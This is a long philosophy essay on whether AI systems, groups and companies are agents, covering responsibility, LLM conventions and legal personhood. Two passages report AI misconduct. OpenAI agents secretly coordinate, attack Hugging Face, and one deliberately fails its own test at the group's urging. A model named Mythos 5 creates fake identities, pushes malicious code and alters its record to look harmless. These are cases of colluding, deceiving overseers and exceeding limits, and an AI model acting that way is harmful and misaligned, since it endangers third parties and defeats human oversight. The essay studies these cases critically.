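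Symons and Abumusab's best argument concerns responsibility. Suppose a car on autopilot hits someone. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, we have to separate the car's decisions from the driver's. A theory on which the car decides nothing makes this harder. The same car may drive well on an empty motorway but badly on a narrow street with an ambulance behind it. In Lisbon, pedestrians might expect a car to mount the pavement to let the ambulance pass, whereas in San Francisco this could alarm them. A driver needs some social agency to handle both cities, and Symons and Abumusab think autopilots have little or none.

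Chatbots, by contrast, operate in the social world, because conversation is a social activity. Symons and Abumusab apply Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for minimal agency to them. A chatbot has individuality because a conversation needs distinguishable participants. It has interactional asymmetry because it adjusts its replies according to its own internal constraints. It has normativity because it follows rules, such as the 23 rules for ethical conversation that DeepMind built into its chatbot Sparrow.

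This stretches the original conditions considerably. Barandiaran and colleagues required a system to produce its own individuality and norms, but Sparrow's developers wrote its rules. A recorded telephone menu also takes a distinguishable part in an exchange and follows rules about what to say next. Symons and Abumusab could accept that the menu has a tiny amount of social agency, since they think social agency comes in degrees. But then calling a chatbot a minimal social agent is not very informative until someone specifies which capacities it has that the menu lacks.

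They acknowledge that chatbots can play the part of an assistant or a servant but generally have no real place in human hierarchies. Chatbots can discuss reasons for what they did, but arguably lack the internal structure needed to reflect on those reasons as an adult can. Something can also be a social agent without being a proper object of praise or blame. The travel agency's chatbot could therefore have enough social agency to reassure or mislead a customer, but not enough to have obligations to him.

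### Agency as something people assign

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, object that Symons and Abumusab still treat agency as something an individual "has". Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people assign to each other when they interact, and that it can vary with the observer and the situation. On this view, it is confused to ask whether AI systems have more agency than they did last year.

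Their framework comes from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman and has two parts. Flexibility covers what someone can do, and accountability covers how others respond. Each has three elements, and the table shows how they apply to the promise.

| Element | Marta | The chatbot with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|
| Control: deciding whether the behaviour occurs | She can phone or not | It can schedule the message or not |
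| Composition: designing the behaviour to achieve something | She works out when to check the timetable | It can work this out too |
| Anticipation: foreseeing how others will react | She expects the customer to be angry if she forgets | It can describe his anger, but whether it expects it is open to dispute |
| Evaluation: receiving praise or blame and giving reasons | He can blame her and ask why | He can ask, but its explanation may not match the cause |
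| Entitlement: having a right to do it | Her job allows her to make such promises | The agency decides what it may offer |
| Obligation: having a duty to do it | She owes him the call | The agency seems to owe him the message |

The chatbot does much better in the first three rows than in the last three. Timaite and Castelle found that AI researchers have also written mostly about the first three. They examined six definitions of agents from the 1990s. All six included control and composition, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any element of accountability. He thought an agent that had benefited from another's action could be expected to return the favour.

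Timaite and Castelle suggest some questions for finding out whether users hold AI agents accountable. Would users blame an agent for a failure, given that blame would achieve little because today's models don't keep learning from experience? Would they give it a gift and expect one in return? If these questions sound absurd, Timaite and Castelle argue, then people are using the word "agent" without giving the systems that status.

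Their political worry is that companies benefit from the word. If the public believes a model acted by itself, some of the blame for a failure may shift from the company to the model, which can't pay compensation. They call this "agency washing", and making AI systems legal persons would make it easier. They would prefer something like a licensing system that settles in advance who is responsible for what, as California has done in granting and withdrawing permission for self-driving cars.

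A company could try to shift blame by describing its product as an independent agent. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the description, but it may still be true. When a dog bites a visitor, we can say that the dog acted and still hold its owner liable. Calling a product an agent shifts blame only if people also assume that whatever acts must be the one held responsible. Rejecting that assumption protects the public just as well as denying that machines act, and it doesn't require taking a side on what agency is.

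### Whether everyone could be wrong

If being an agent consists in being treated as one, then a whole society can't be mistaken about who or what is an agent. Some things do work this way. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and it would stop being money if everyone stopped accepting it.

Agency does not seem to depend on whether others recognise it. Suppose doctors and relatives believe for months that a woman with locked-in syndrome is unconscious, until someone notices that she is answering questions with her eyes. She had been listening, deciding and trying to attract attention all along, although nobody treated her as an agent. Similarly, if a town treated a talking ticket machine as an agent and then discovered that it had been playing recorded phrases at random, people would say that they had been wrong about it, not that it had just lost its agency.

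Timaite and Castelle also seem to need this possibility of error. They compare researchers who look for deception in language models to the witch-doctors of the Azande, a people of central Africa, who used divination to find the hidden agent behind a misfortune. The comparison works as a criticism only if the witch-doctors could find an agent where there was none. At one point Timaite and Castelle say that language models are agents, but only for those researchers. This is consistent with their theory, but it means they can't say the researchers are mistaken.

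Symons and Abumusab are therefore right that users' opinions can't settle whether a chatbot is an agent. But opinions and practices do settle some related questions. What Marta's employer and the courts accept determines whether she is entitled to make promises for the agency and whether the chatbot's words bind it.

Studies of what people attribute to machines give another reason for caution, because the results are uneven. Batya Friedman (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students, who presumably knew how computers worked. She found that 83% attributed decisions or intentions to computers, but only 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

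The split seen with computers in the 1990s persists with newer machines. Timaite and Castelle cite a 2024 experiment in which some people who talked to ChatGPT saw it as an agent and others did not. They also cite research suggesting that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable. Symons and Abumusab note that people who work with robots tend not to report a sense of acting jointly with them.

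In 2025, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming published an experiment in which 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities and then decided whether to follow its advice. Those who credited it with more intelligence, including reasoning and planning, followed the advice more. Those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, tended to follow it less. Treating something as an agent therefore covers more than one attitude. People can rely on a machine's plans without thinking that it has feelings. They can also talk warmly to a machine that they don't believe is real. Symons and Abumusab mention a user who told a therapy chatbot that she knew it wasn't real, then sent it her family's holiday pictures.

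### Conventions among language models

So far the other party has always been human. Machines also deal with each other, and Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models would develop conventions of their own. The journal *Science Advances* published the work in 2025. Their experiment used a "naming game", which works like this:

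1. The software picks two agents at random from a population of 24.
2. Each agent sees the same ten letters in a random order and picks one without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent receives a record of its last five games, and the software picks another pair.

At first, an agent had about one chance in ten of matching its partner, which gave an average score of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points a game. But every population came to agree on one letter. Three of the four models reached agreement by the fifteenth round, and populations of 200 also reached agreement. No agent could observe the whole group or had any incentive to make it agree.

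The populations also developed preferences that their members lacked at the start. When the only letters were Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is consistent with no preference. But an agent that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, whereas one that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences accumulated until M became the stronger convention.

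The researchers overturned an established convention by adding agents that always chose the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. The model with the lowest figure was tested in a population of 48, where 2% is a single agent. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the conventions were spontaneous. The models' training text probably includes research on such games, so the agents may have reproduced behaviour described there. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most of the models' answers identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that the players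 would converge. They also objected that the software itself favoured a letter once two agents had matched on it.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that repeating a successful letter helps a pair but can hinder a population, because different pairs will settle on different letters. Knowing the best move for two players therefore doesn't explain how 24 agree. It also doesn't explain why a few stubborn agents could change the convention, or why some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter with no stubborn agents present. These are good replies to the idea that the models were reciting a known result, but they don't exclude the more modest possibility that the models learned from human text how to adapt to a partner. Barrie and Törnberg observe that economics students, who have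 studied such games, are more likely than others to reach the expected outcome.

Another finding in the reply matters more for participation. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. This was a reasonable inference, since the prompt described a game for two. But it means the agents probably shared a convention without taking it to be a group's. The prompt also asked each model to say what "Player 1" should pick, as if it were advising someone else.

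Human conventions usually involve more than matching behaviour. When someone drives on the wrong side of the road, other drivers are surprised, but they also think he has done something wrong and sound their horns. In the naming game, when an agent picked the unpopular letter, its partner lost 50 points and had no way to complain. Tomasello would call this coordination individual, because each agent adjusts to the others for the sake of its own score.

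### The agents that organised themselves

A much larger case of coordination occurred outside any experiment on social behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how the agents had worked together and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

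Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that one agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. Over the next several days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. They shared what they had learned and divided large problems into smaller tasks. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments they received.

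This looks much more like participation than the naming game does. The agents knew there were others, addressed them, and took on different roles. Some also seem to have put the group's aims before their own. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent whose written reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". The agent tried to delay, then apparently let the others persuade it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own test. David Rein, a METR employee who had not worked on the investigation, called the arrangement a "complex mini-society of AIs".

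The evidence has weaknesses. The three investigators had far too many messages to read, about 70,000, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had taken part. Mother Jones reports that they didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have. The published excerpts were chosen for being striking, so they may also misrepresent the messages as a whole.

The word "sacrifice" can mislead here, because an agent that fails a test loses nothing it needs, whereas a chimpanzee that gave up its share of the meat would go hungry. Like the simulated agents that seemed to want to survive, the agent may also have been imitating human writing, which has many swarms whose members give themselves up for the group. Still, it gave up its own score because others asked it to, so it is hard to describe this behaviour as 1,200 systems each pursuing its own score. That makes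 it better evidence of a shared goal than anything in the naming game.

Gilbert would ask whether the agents were committed to one another, and division of labour doesn't show that they were. Dispatch software can assign jobs to hundreds of drivers without anyone owing anyone an explanation. The exchange about obeying the collective comes closer to showing commitment, because it contains a demand, some reluctance and an attempt to persuade. But we would need to know whether the other agents reproached those that refused or dropped out, or simply gave the job to another agent.

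Researchers could find out with a version of the experiment on toddlers and chimpanzees. They would let a group of agents divide up a harmless task in a safe simulation, then have one agent stop halfway without explanation. If the others merely reassigned its work, they would be treating it as a failed component. If they asked it why it had stopped, reminded it of what it had agreed to and trusted it less afterwards, they would be acting much more like Marta's customer. The instructions could leave out all social language to reduce the influence of stories about teams and swarms. In some groups, the agent that stopped could be one that had joined without agreeing to anything. Agents that reproached it as much as one that had agreed would be making the same mistake as two-year-olds.

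Even agents that passed this test would be answerable only to each other. When the attack on Hugging Face became public, nobody asked the 700 agents to account for it. OpenAI had to explain what had happened, and it slowed some of its research and tightened its security.

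## Companies and courts as a comparison

OpenAI published an explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. Employees wrote it, but readers took it as the company's own account. If companies really act, as this way of talking suggests, an agent doesn't need a single living body or a single mind. That would remove two common reasons for denying that a machine could act. The comparison is limited, though, because a company consists of people who each have a body and a mind.

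### What makes a group an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out the best-known conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, a person goes to the kitchen because they believe there is tea there and want some. An airline cancels a route because its accounts show that the route loses money and its board has set a profit target. None of these states has to be conscious or in a brain.

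List and Pettit judge an agent's rationality by how well its attitudes fit with its environment, with each other and with its actions, as Laukyte (2017) explains in *Artificial agents among us*. Laukyte says we can't treat a thermostat as a rational agent if it registers 15 degrees, is set to 25, and responds by bringing the room to 10. These standards are low enough that a working thermostat might meet them.

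Many groups do not qualify as agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, excludes the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. He also excludes workers on strike, who act together and may have a joint commitment of the kind Gilbert describes, because he thinks each worker remains a separate agent.

List's argument that firms and states are real agents has two premises:

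1. We cannot make sense of what some organised groups do without treating them as agents.
2. If we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property.

The second premise relies on the same reasoning that leads people to accept gravity and electromagnetic fields. To support the first premise, List points out that economists explain firms as rational pursuers of profit, and that political scientists model the Cold War as a game between two rational players. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does.

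The first premise is easier to doubt. These models show that it is useful to treat firms as agents, but List's argument requires it to be indispensable. Economists can also explain a firm's behaviour by its managers' pay and their conflicts with shareholders. But suppose an airline runs a loss-making route for thirty years to keep its rivals out of an airport, and by the end everyone who worked there at the start has left. The airline's aim easily explains why the policy outlasted them, which would be hard to see from a record of what each employee wanted. A sceptic could answer that the policy lasted because each generation of managers took it over from the last.

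### Three judges and one verdict

A better-known argument for group agency comes from how courts reach verdicts. Pettit discusses an example that Kornhauser and Sager published in 1993. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is he liable? |
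|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopted the majority's view in every column, it would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. Given the law, these three judgments are inconsistent.

The court can avoid the contradiction in two ways. If it votes only on the verdict, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, he loses, although only Judge A thinks he should.

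If the court votes on the premises, its verdict doesn't depend only on how many judges think the defendant is liable. Imagine a second court in which Judge A votes as before, but B and C both find a contract and no breach. One judge still thinks the defendant is liable and two think he isn't, but now a majority finds no breach, so the court finds for the defendant. The two courts reach opposite verdicts even though their judges have the same opinions about liability.

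Suppose the law also required the breach to have caused a loss, and each judge rejected a different one of the three conditions. Each condition would have a two-to-one majority, so the court would find the defendant liable even though all three judges thought he was not.

List draws on formal results that generalise this. A rational group's view on an issue generally can't be a fixed function, such as majority rule, of its members' views on that issue alone. So "the court thinks he is liable" doesn't always mean that most of the judges think so.

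This does not prove that the court is an agent. Once the court has chosen a procedure, the judges' opinions on the premises determine the verdict. A spreadsheet could count the votes on each premise and print "liable", and nobody would conclude that a new agent had formed a belief. To meet List and Pettit's conditions, the court would also need to have aims and act on its judgments. A court comes somewhat closer to meeting these conditions when it follows its own earlier decisions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes testing this idea on appellate courts, because their judges' opinions are unusually open to inspection.

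Members can also manipulate the procedure. Judge B believes there was a contract but thinks the defendant should win. If B pretends to find no contract, that premise loses its majority and the defendant wins. The court's official view is then that there was no contract, though two of its three judges privately think there was. It is hard to call this the court's belief about the evidence when it depends on one judge's tactics.

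### Corporate decisions and "as if" intentions

The philosopher Peter French thought a company's intentions lay in the way it is organised. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), French argued in 1979 that a corporation has an "internal decision structure", which consists of a chart of who has authority over whom and rules for making corporate decisions. Together, the chart and rules turn individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision.

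Suppose the five directors of a travel agency vote to open an office in Lyon. One wants to annoy a competitor, another would like to live there, and the other three believe a sales forecast. Under the agency's rules, their votes count as one decision, and the minutes list the forecast as the reason. On French's view, we can describe the same event as five people raising their hands or as the agency deciding to expand. Anscombe's man at the pump also did one thing that had several true descriptions, but they were all about the same man, whereas French's second description introduces a new agent.

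In Fourie's judgment, Manuel Velasquez made the strongest sustained objection. In 1983 he argued that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. The corporation carries out their intentions, though he admitted that it also shapes them. In 2003 he added that a person's intentions are literally present in a conscious mind, while a group has intentions only in an "as if" sense. We may describe a company as if it had intentions because it behaves rather like a person, or the law may require us to treat it as if it had them.

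The 1983 argument is not decisive, because a person's actions also begin with events in nerve cells and we still attribute them to the person. Velasquez could answer that nerve cells have no intentions of their own, whereas the directors do, so we can attribute the decision to the directors instead. This is a good reply, but it can't be used to defend the same argument about machines, since the parts of a language model have no intentions either.

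His later argument applies to machines more directly. If intentions require a conscious mind, then neither unconscious machines nor companies, however organised, have them. Functionalists, who define a mental state only by its causal role, would reject the requirement. Much of the disagreement about machines therefore also arises for companies, so the comparison is unlikely to settle it.

### List's parallel

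List takes the functionalist view that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". He holds that we can even regard a group agent as an AI system whose hardware is social. We can predict both companies and sophisticated AI systems by treating them as agents. For Dennett that would be enough to make them agents, but List treats it only as good evidence that they meet his conditions for agency.

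List is mainly interested in what this implies for responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible and that the company was sloppy "from top to bottom". Yet the courts never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List thinks the law might have avoided it by holding the company itself responsible.

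Similar gaps could arise with machines. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour, even though its developers tested it carefully and the hospital used it properly. A doctor who made the same mistake might be to blame, but here nobody seems fully to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that this will happen with any learning machine whose behaviour its makers cannot predict. List thinks unpredictability alone does not excuse the makers, but he accepts that such gaps could arise.

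A gap does not prove that there is something to fill it. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which nobody is responsible, and that is no reason to blame the hurricane. List therefore requires three things of anything we hold responsible:

- Moral agency: it can judge which of its options are right or wrong and respond to those judgments.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it.
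- Control: it can choose between its options.

List argues that a well-run company can meet the first condition because it has ethics committees and compliance departments. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that we can challenge what it does by giving it moral reasons. List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be conversable too, though he does not claim that any is yet. Laukyte argues that if artificial agents meet the conditions on which we give rights to companies, it would be inconsistent to refuse them similar rights merely because they are not human.

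### The case against holding either responsible

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, accept much of the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that even if groups and robots are agents, neither is morally responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the members of a group keep control. People create a group for a purpose of their own, which becomes the core of the group's values, and they design its decision procedure. If a court's verdict differs from what most of its judges think, that is because they wanted a procedure that could have this result. The group can act only through people who knowingly do their part. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that ultimate responsibility stays with the members, and that it would be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right.

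This argument works well for a club with six members. It is less convincing for a company with 100,000 employees, most of whom had no part in designing its procedures and couldn't change them. They control their own work, but may see too little of the company to know what that work contributes to.

Hakli and Mäkelä recognise that the argument does not apply to robots, because a robot can eventually act without continuous human control. So they offer a second argument, about the robot's history. They suppose that engineers have given a robot everything moral agency seems to require, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values. They say the robot might still not be a moral agent, because it matters how it came to have these capacities.

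Hakli and Mäkelä base this on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she values her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests until manipulators secretly replace her values with Ann's. They now think and act alike, but only Ann is autonomous, because Beth's new values are not really hers. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, a robot is in Beth's position because someone else gave it its values too.

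Beth, however, lost values she already had, whereas a robot that had its values from the start has lost nothing. In that respect it is more like a child whose parents shaped her outlook before she could object. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later regrets the killing and becomes a peace activist. We would surely hold him responsible for his new life. As with Korsgaard's principles, a robot's ability to reconsider its values would seem to matter more than who supplied them. The argument also does not obviously cover machines that nobody designed, such as the systems List mentions that could evolve in an artificial environment.

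In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä also reject a compromise that some philosophers have suggested, in which people and machines working together form a "hybrid" agent and the machine bears part of the responsibility for what that agent does. They argue that if a robot cannot be a moral agent at all, it cannot be partly responsible either.

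### The people inside a company

Hakli and Mäkelä's two arguments reflect a more basic difference between companies and machines. A company responds to moral reasons because people in it do. When a traveller complains that an agency cancelled his honeymoon, he can reach someone who knows what a honeymoon is and may feel ashamed. A director can read the complaint, see that the policy was wrong and persuade the other directors to change it.

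In his notes, List says that a group agent is made up of people, whereas people usually only cause an AI system to exist. He thinks this makes the machine more independent than the company, since it can keep working with little or no human input. Parents also cause their children to exist, and we don't normally hold them responsible for what those children do as adults. He thinks a company may respond to moral reasons through its members, and a machine could do so by some other mechanism.

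Companies are evidence that an organisation can respond to moral reasons with the help of people who understand them. Every company we know of has had this help, so companies are not evidence that a system could respond to moral reasons without it, though that may be possible.

Suppose a travel agency gradually replaces its staff with language-model agents, first the booking clerks, then the complaints department, and finally the directors. The organisation chart, the rules and the bank account stay the same, and the firm still cuts its prices when sales fall. If the firm acted when people worked there, it is hard to say when it stopped. But when a traveller complains about a cancellation, the complaint now reaches nobody who could be ashamed of it, and the explanation he receives may have little to do with the actual cause. Comparing machines with companies therefore gives stronger support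 to the claim that machines can act than to the claim that they can answer for their actions. Velasquez would conclude instead that the people who used to work at the firm were its only real agents.

### Acting in law

The law allows companies to act even though philosophers disagree about whether they are agents. Fourie distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse when discussing AI. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or duties. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions, as a tenant does by signing a lease. Moral agency concerns someone's motives for acting, especially their intentions. A newborn baby has legal personhood but neither legal nor moral agency.

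Fourie then classifies agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight types, which he sorts by how widely people accept them. Some examples in the table are not his.

| Type | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who tells a lie | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
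| Collective, legal, non-human | A company that buys a building | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation that bears guilt for a war | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A company to blame for a disaster | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An AI system that could make contracts | Controversial |
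| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system to blame for a lie | Controversial |

A company appears in the table twice. Hardly anyone doubts that it can buy a building, because the law has rules about who can sign for it, but people still dispute whether it can be morally at fault. Lawmakers could give an AI system similar powers without deciding whether it has intentions, so their doing so would not be evidence that it has any.

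Fourie thinks we may have to consider legal agency for AI systems, because it can be hard to trace a system's actions to any particular human decision. He cites an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. To reach its assigned goal, the model created several fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie would make legal agency an additional layer of accountability, with developers and users as responsible as before. He admits that it would be even harder to work out the systems' duties and rights, and what should happen when they break the rules.

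The comparison with companies doesn't help much in deciding whether a model should be legally liable. A fine can change how a company behaves because the company has money that its owners and managers don't want to lose. A model has no money unless someone sets up a fund for it, and that fund could compensate victims whether or not the law treated the model as an agent.

### Conditions for high-stakes systems

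List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if either the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility. He would also require companies and other powerful organisations to show that they are fit to be held responsible before operating in such settings.

A self-driving car might have to choose between hitting a child and swerving, which could damage a parked car's mirror or slightly injure its own passengers. Nobody can foresee every such situation, so List wants the car to make moral decisions itself. Engineers could write moral rules into its software, which would make it easier to check but might leave out something important. Or they could train it on thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response, which might bring it closer to human judgment but would make it harder to verify.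 He also supports fitting such systems with a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, so that investigators can find out why they acted as they did.

A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both halves of List's condition. It argues that requiring machines to be moral agents is too demanding. A medical system might diagnose patients better than doctors do without ever becoming a moral agent, and regulators could test it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. But List would still allow the system if someone accepted liability for it, so the reply's objection to the liability requirement matters more.

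List describes a responsibility gap as a case in which no person is fully responsible. A reply to List argues that making someone fully liable in such a case gives them more responsibility than they deserve. In a company, some members have control and have agreed to answer for it. But the makers of a medical system that keeps learning may lose contact with it after selling it, and the hospital may not notice every change. The reply suggests no-fault insurance instead, which would pay injured patients without making anyone liable.

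The unfairness seems smaller if we distinguish liability from blame. A food company that has to pay for a contaminated batch, despite careful checks, is paying one of the costs of its business. The company that sells a diagnostic system also profits from it, and can buy insurance and charge more. According to the reply, this is the most plausible version of List's proposal, but it is then just ordinary corporate liability and has nothing to do with machines being agents. That seems correct. Insurance could still get money to an injured patient faster than a lawsuit. But unless the makers of less accurate systems paid more for it, they would have little financial reason to improve them.

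## Whether machines are only instruments of human action

When a company pays for harm that its product caused, we can describe the case without saying that the product acted. Some philosophers think we should describe everything machines do this way. A hammer drives in a nail only in the sense that someone drives the nail in with it. On their view, a language-model agent that books a train is the same kind of tool, though a much more complicated one, and only people and other living things act.

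### The product without the activity

In *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?*, John Preston notes that we say mousetraps catch mice, dishwashers wash dishes and calculators calculate. Such talk usually misleads nobody, but he thinks we have come to take it literally with computers. The name is an accident, because when Alan Turing was writing, a "computer" was a person who did computations. If someone had called the new machines "EDMs", for electronic digital machines, we might still use "computer" for the person and think of an EDM as something that person uses.

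Preston calls such machines "replacing-technologies", and he distinguishes a human activity from its product. Before calculators, a shopkeeper who wanted the day's total had to add up the sales. The adding was the activity and the total was the product. With a calculator she gets the total, but in his view no adding has taken place, because what happens inside the device isn't what people used to do to get that result. He concludes that computers do not compute and that we use them to replace computing. People are tempted to suppose that computers think because computers save the effort of thinking, whereas older tools mostly saved physical effort.

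The distinction between activity and product is useful, but different processes can still be the same activity. Someone using an abacus and someone adding in columns on paper are both adding. A replacement can also do what the person they replaced did, as a substitute teacher does. So even if a booking agent replaces a travel clerk's work, it could still be doing that work. Preston needs to show that the process inside a machine is the wrong kind.

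### Whether mechanical steps can add up to an action

His main reason concerns intentionality, the feature of thoughts and desires that makes them about something. Preston says we can always break a computer's operations down into steps that have no intentionality. In a Turing machine, the theoretical model behind modern computers, these steps include scanning a square on a tape, erasing its symbol and writing another. We can also break down human actions, but only into simpler actions. Making tea consists of filling the kettle, boiling the water and pouring it, and a person does each of these on purpose. He considers this a logical difference, so a more complex computer would only contain more mechanical steps.

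However, human actions do not break down into simpler actions forever. A woman fills the kettle by turning the tap, and turns the tap by moving her fingers, but she doesn't normally move her fingers by doing something else on purpose. The muscle contractions and nerve signals below that level are no more intentional than the erasing of a symbol. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they reject this kind of argument for that conclusion. They point out that human agency also consists of "dumb" processes at the level of neurons, and that what matters is how a system organises its processes.

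Preston could answer that nerve signals are events in the woman's body and not parts of her action of turning the tap. That seems right, but a defender of machines can say the same about a machine that books a train. Booking breaks down into searching a timetable, comparing the results and paying, while the switching of a transistor is an event in the hardware. If we stop at the smallest purposeful step when we analyse a person, we need a reason not to stop there when we analyse a machine. It would be circular to answer that the machine's steps are not really purposeful, because the argument was supposed to prove that.

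His claim that more mechanical steps could never produce thought also relies on intuitions about small machines. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to summarise a short essay. A person who took ten seconds over each operation and worked 40 hours a week would need around 500 million years. They doubt that intuitions about small machines can be trusted at this scale. But a large number of operations is not evidence of agency, since a weather forecast also requires an enormous number.

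### The words we use for machines

Preston also argues that very few mental terms apply to computers. We say that a computer is searching, or waiting for an instruction, but not that it hopes, fears, regrets or reconsiders. He thinks such terms belong together, so we can seriously apply one to something only if others could apply to it too. Someone who wants rain, for instance, can hope for it and be disappointed when it stays dry. Using a few of these words for a machine therefore means little, and people use them for dolls too.

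The list has grown since he wrote. When a ticket sells out and a booking agent drops its plan and makes another, "reconsidering" describes this naturally, though "regretting" still seems out of place. But the length of the list isn't a good test. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), an exchange first presented in 1991, the philosopher Larry Hauser mentions his cat. She knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out, but she can't do arithmetic and presumably doesn't contemplate anything. Having few kinds of mental states doesn't make the ones she has unreal. Hauser says that anyone who requires further abilities should explain which ones and why.

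A better form of the objection would be about how well a system's attitudes fit together. A cat's wish to go out and its fear of the dog next door together lead it to wait at the door until the dog has gone. Language models' stated preferences are consistent in some experiments but shift with the wording in others.

Preston then gives two reasons why people speak as if computers act. One is that computers do things people used to have to think about. Nobody is tempted to say that the computer controlling a car's engine is thinking, because it doesn't replace any human thinking. The other is that most people don't know how computers work, and a full mechanical description would be far too long to use. He regards both reasons as merely practical, and he objects to Dennett's intentional stance on the same ground, that a description can be convenient without being true.

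Describing a machine as having goals is convenient, but a convenient description can also be true. We explain a friend's trip to the shop by saying she wanted milk, partly because nobody could explain it neuron by neuron, but she really did want milk. To find out whether a machine really has goals, researchers have to look for internal states that function as goals. Sen Sharma and colleagues did this when they altered activity in a coding model and it carried out a different task. Their evidence does not depend on the convenience of talking about goals, but it leaves open whether a state that functions like a goal is enough for action.

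### Whether a calculator calculates

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, defended a similar view by distinguishing the actions people perform with instruments from the operations of the instruments themselves. He argued that computers don't even do arithmetic, because they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings, and a symbol carries information for a system only if it is relevant to that system. Philosophers use the term "derived intentionality" for meaning that a sign has only because people interpret it. For example, a thermometer reading of 39 degrees has no meaning for the thermometer, but a nurse interprets it as a sign of fever.

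In an earlier paper, which Hauser discusses, Dretske argued that computers lacked the causal connection between a person's thoughts and the things they are about. The sight or sound of a dog can prompt a person to think about dogs, but a computer of the time could store the rule that all dogs are animals without ever responding to a dog.

Hauser defends his pocket calculator, which he calls Cal, with a short argument:

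1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Hauser rejects any test of real calculation that people would fail, or that we could never know other people passed. He thinks people would fail Dretske's test. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and it would be absurd to say that most of the words in Helen Keller's books meant little to her because she could neither see nor hear. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske because nobody can see a number and numbers don't cause anything. If being able to count things is enough of a connection to numbers, Hauser thinks a calculator that can count key presses has it too.

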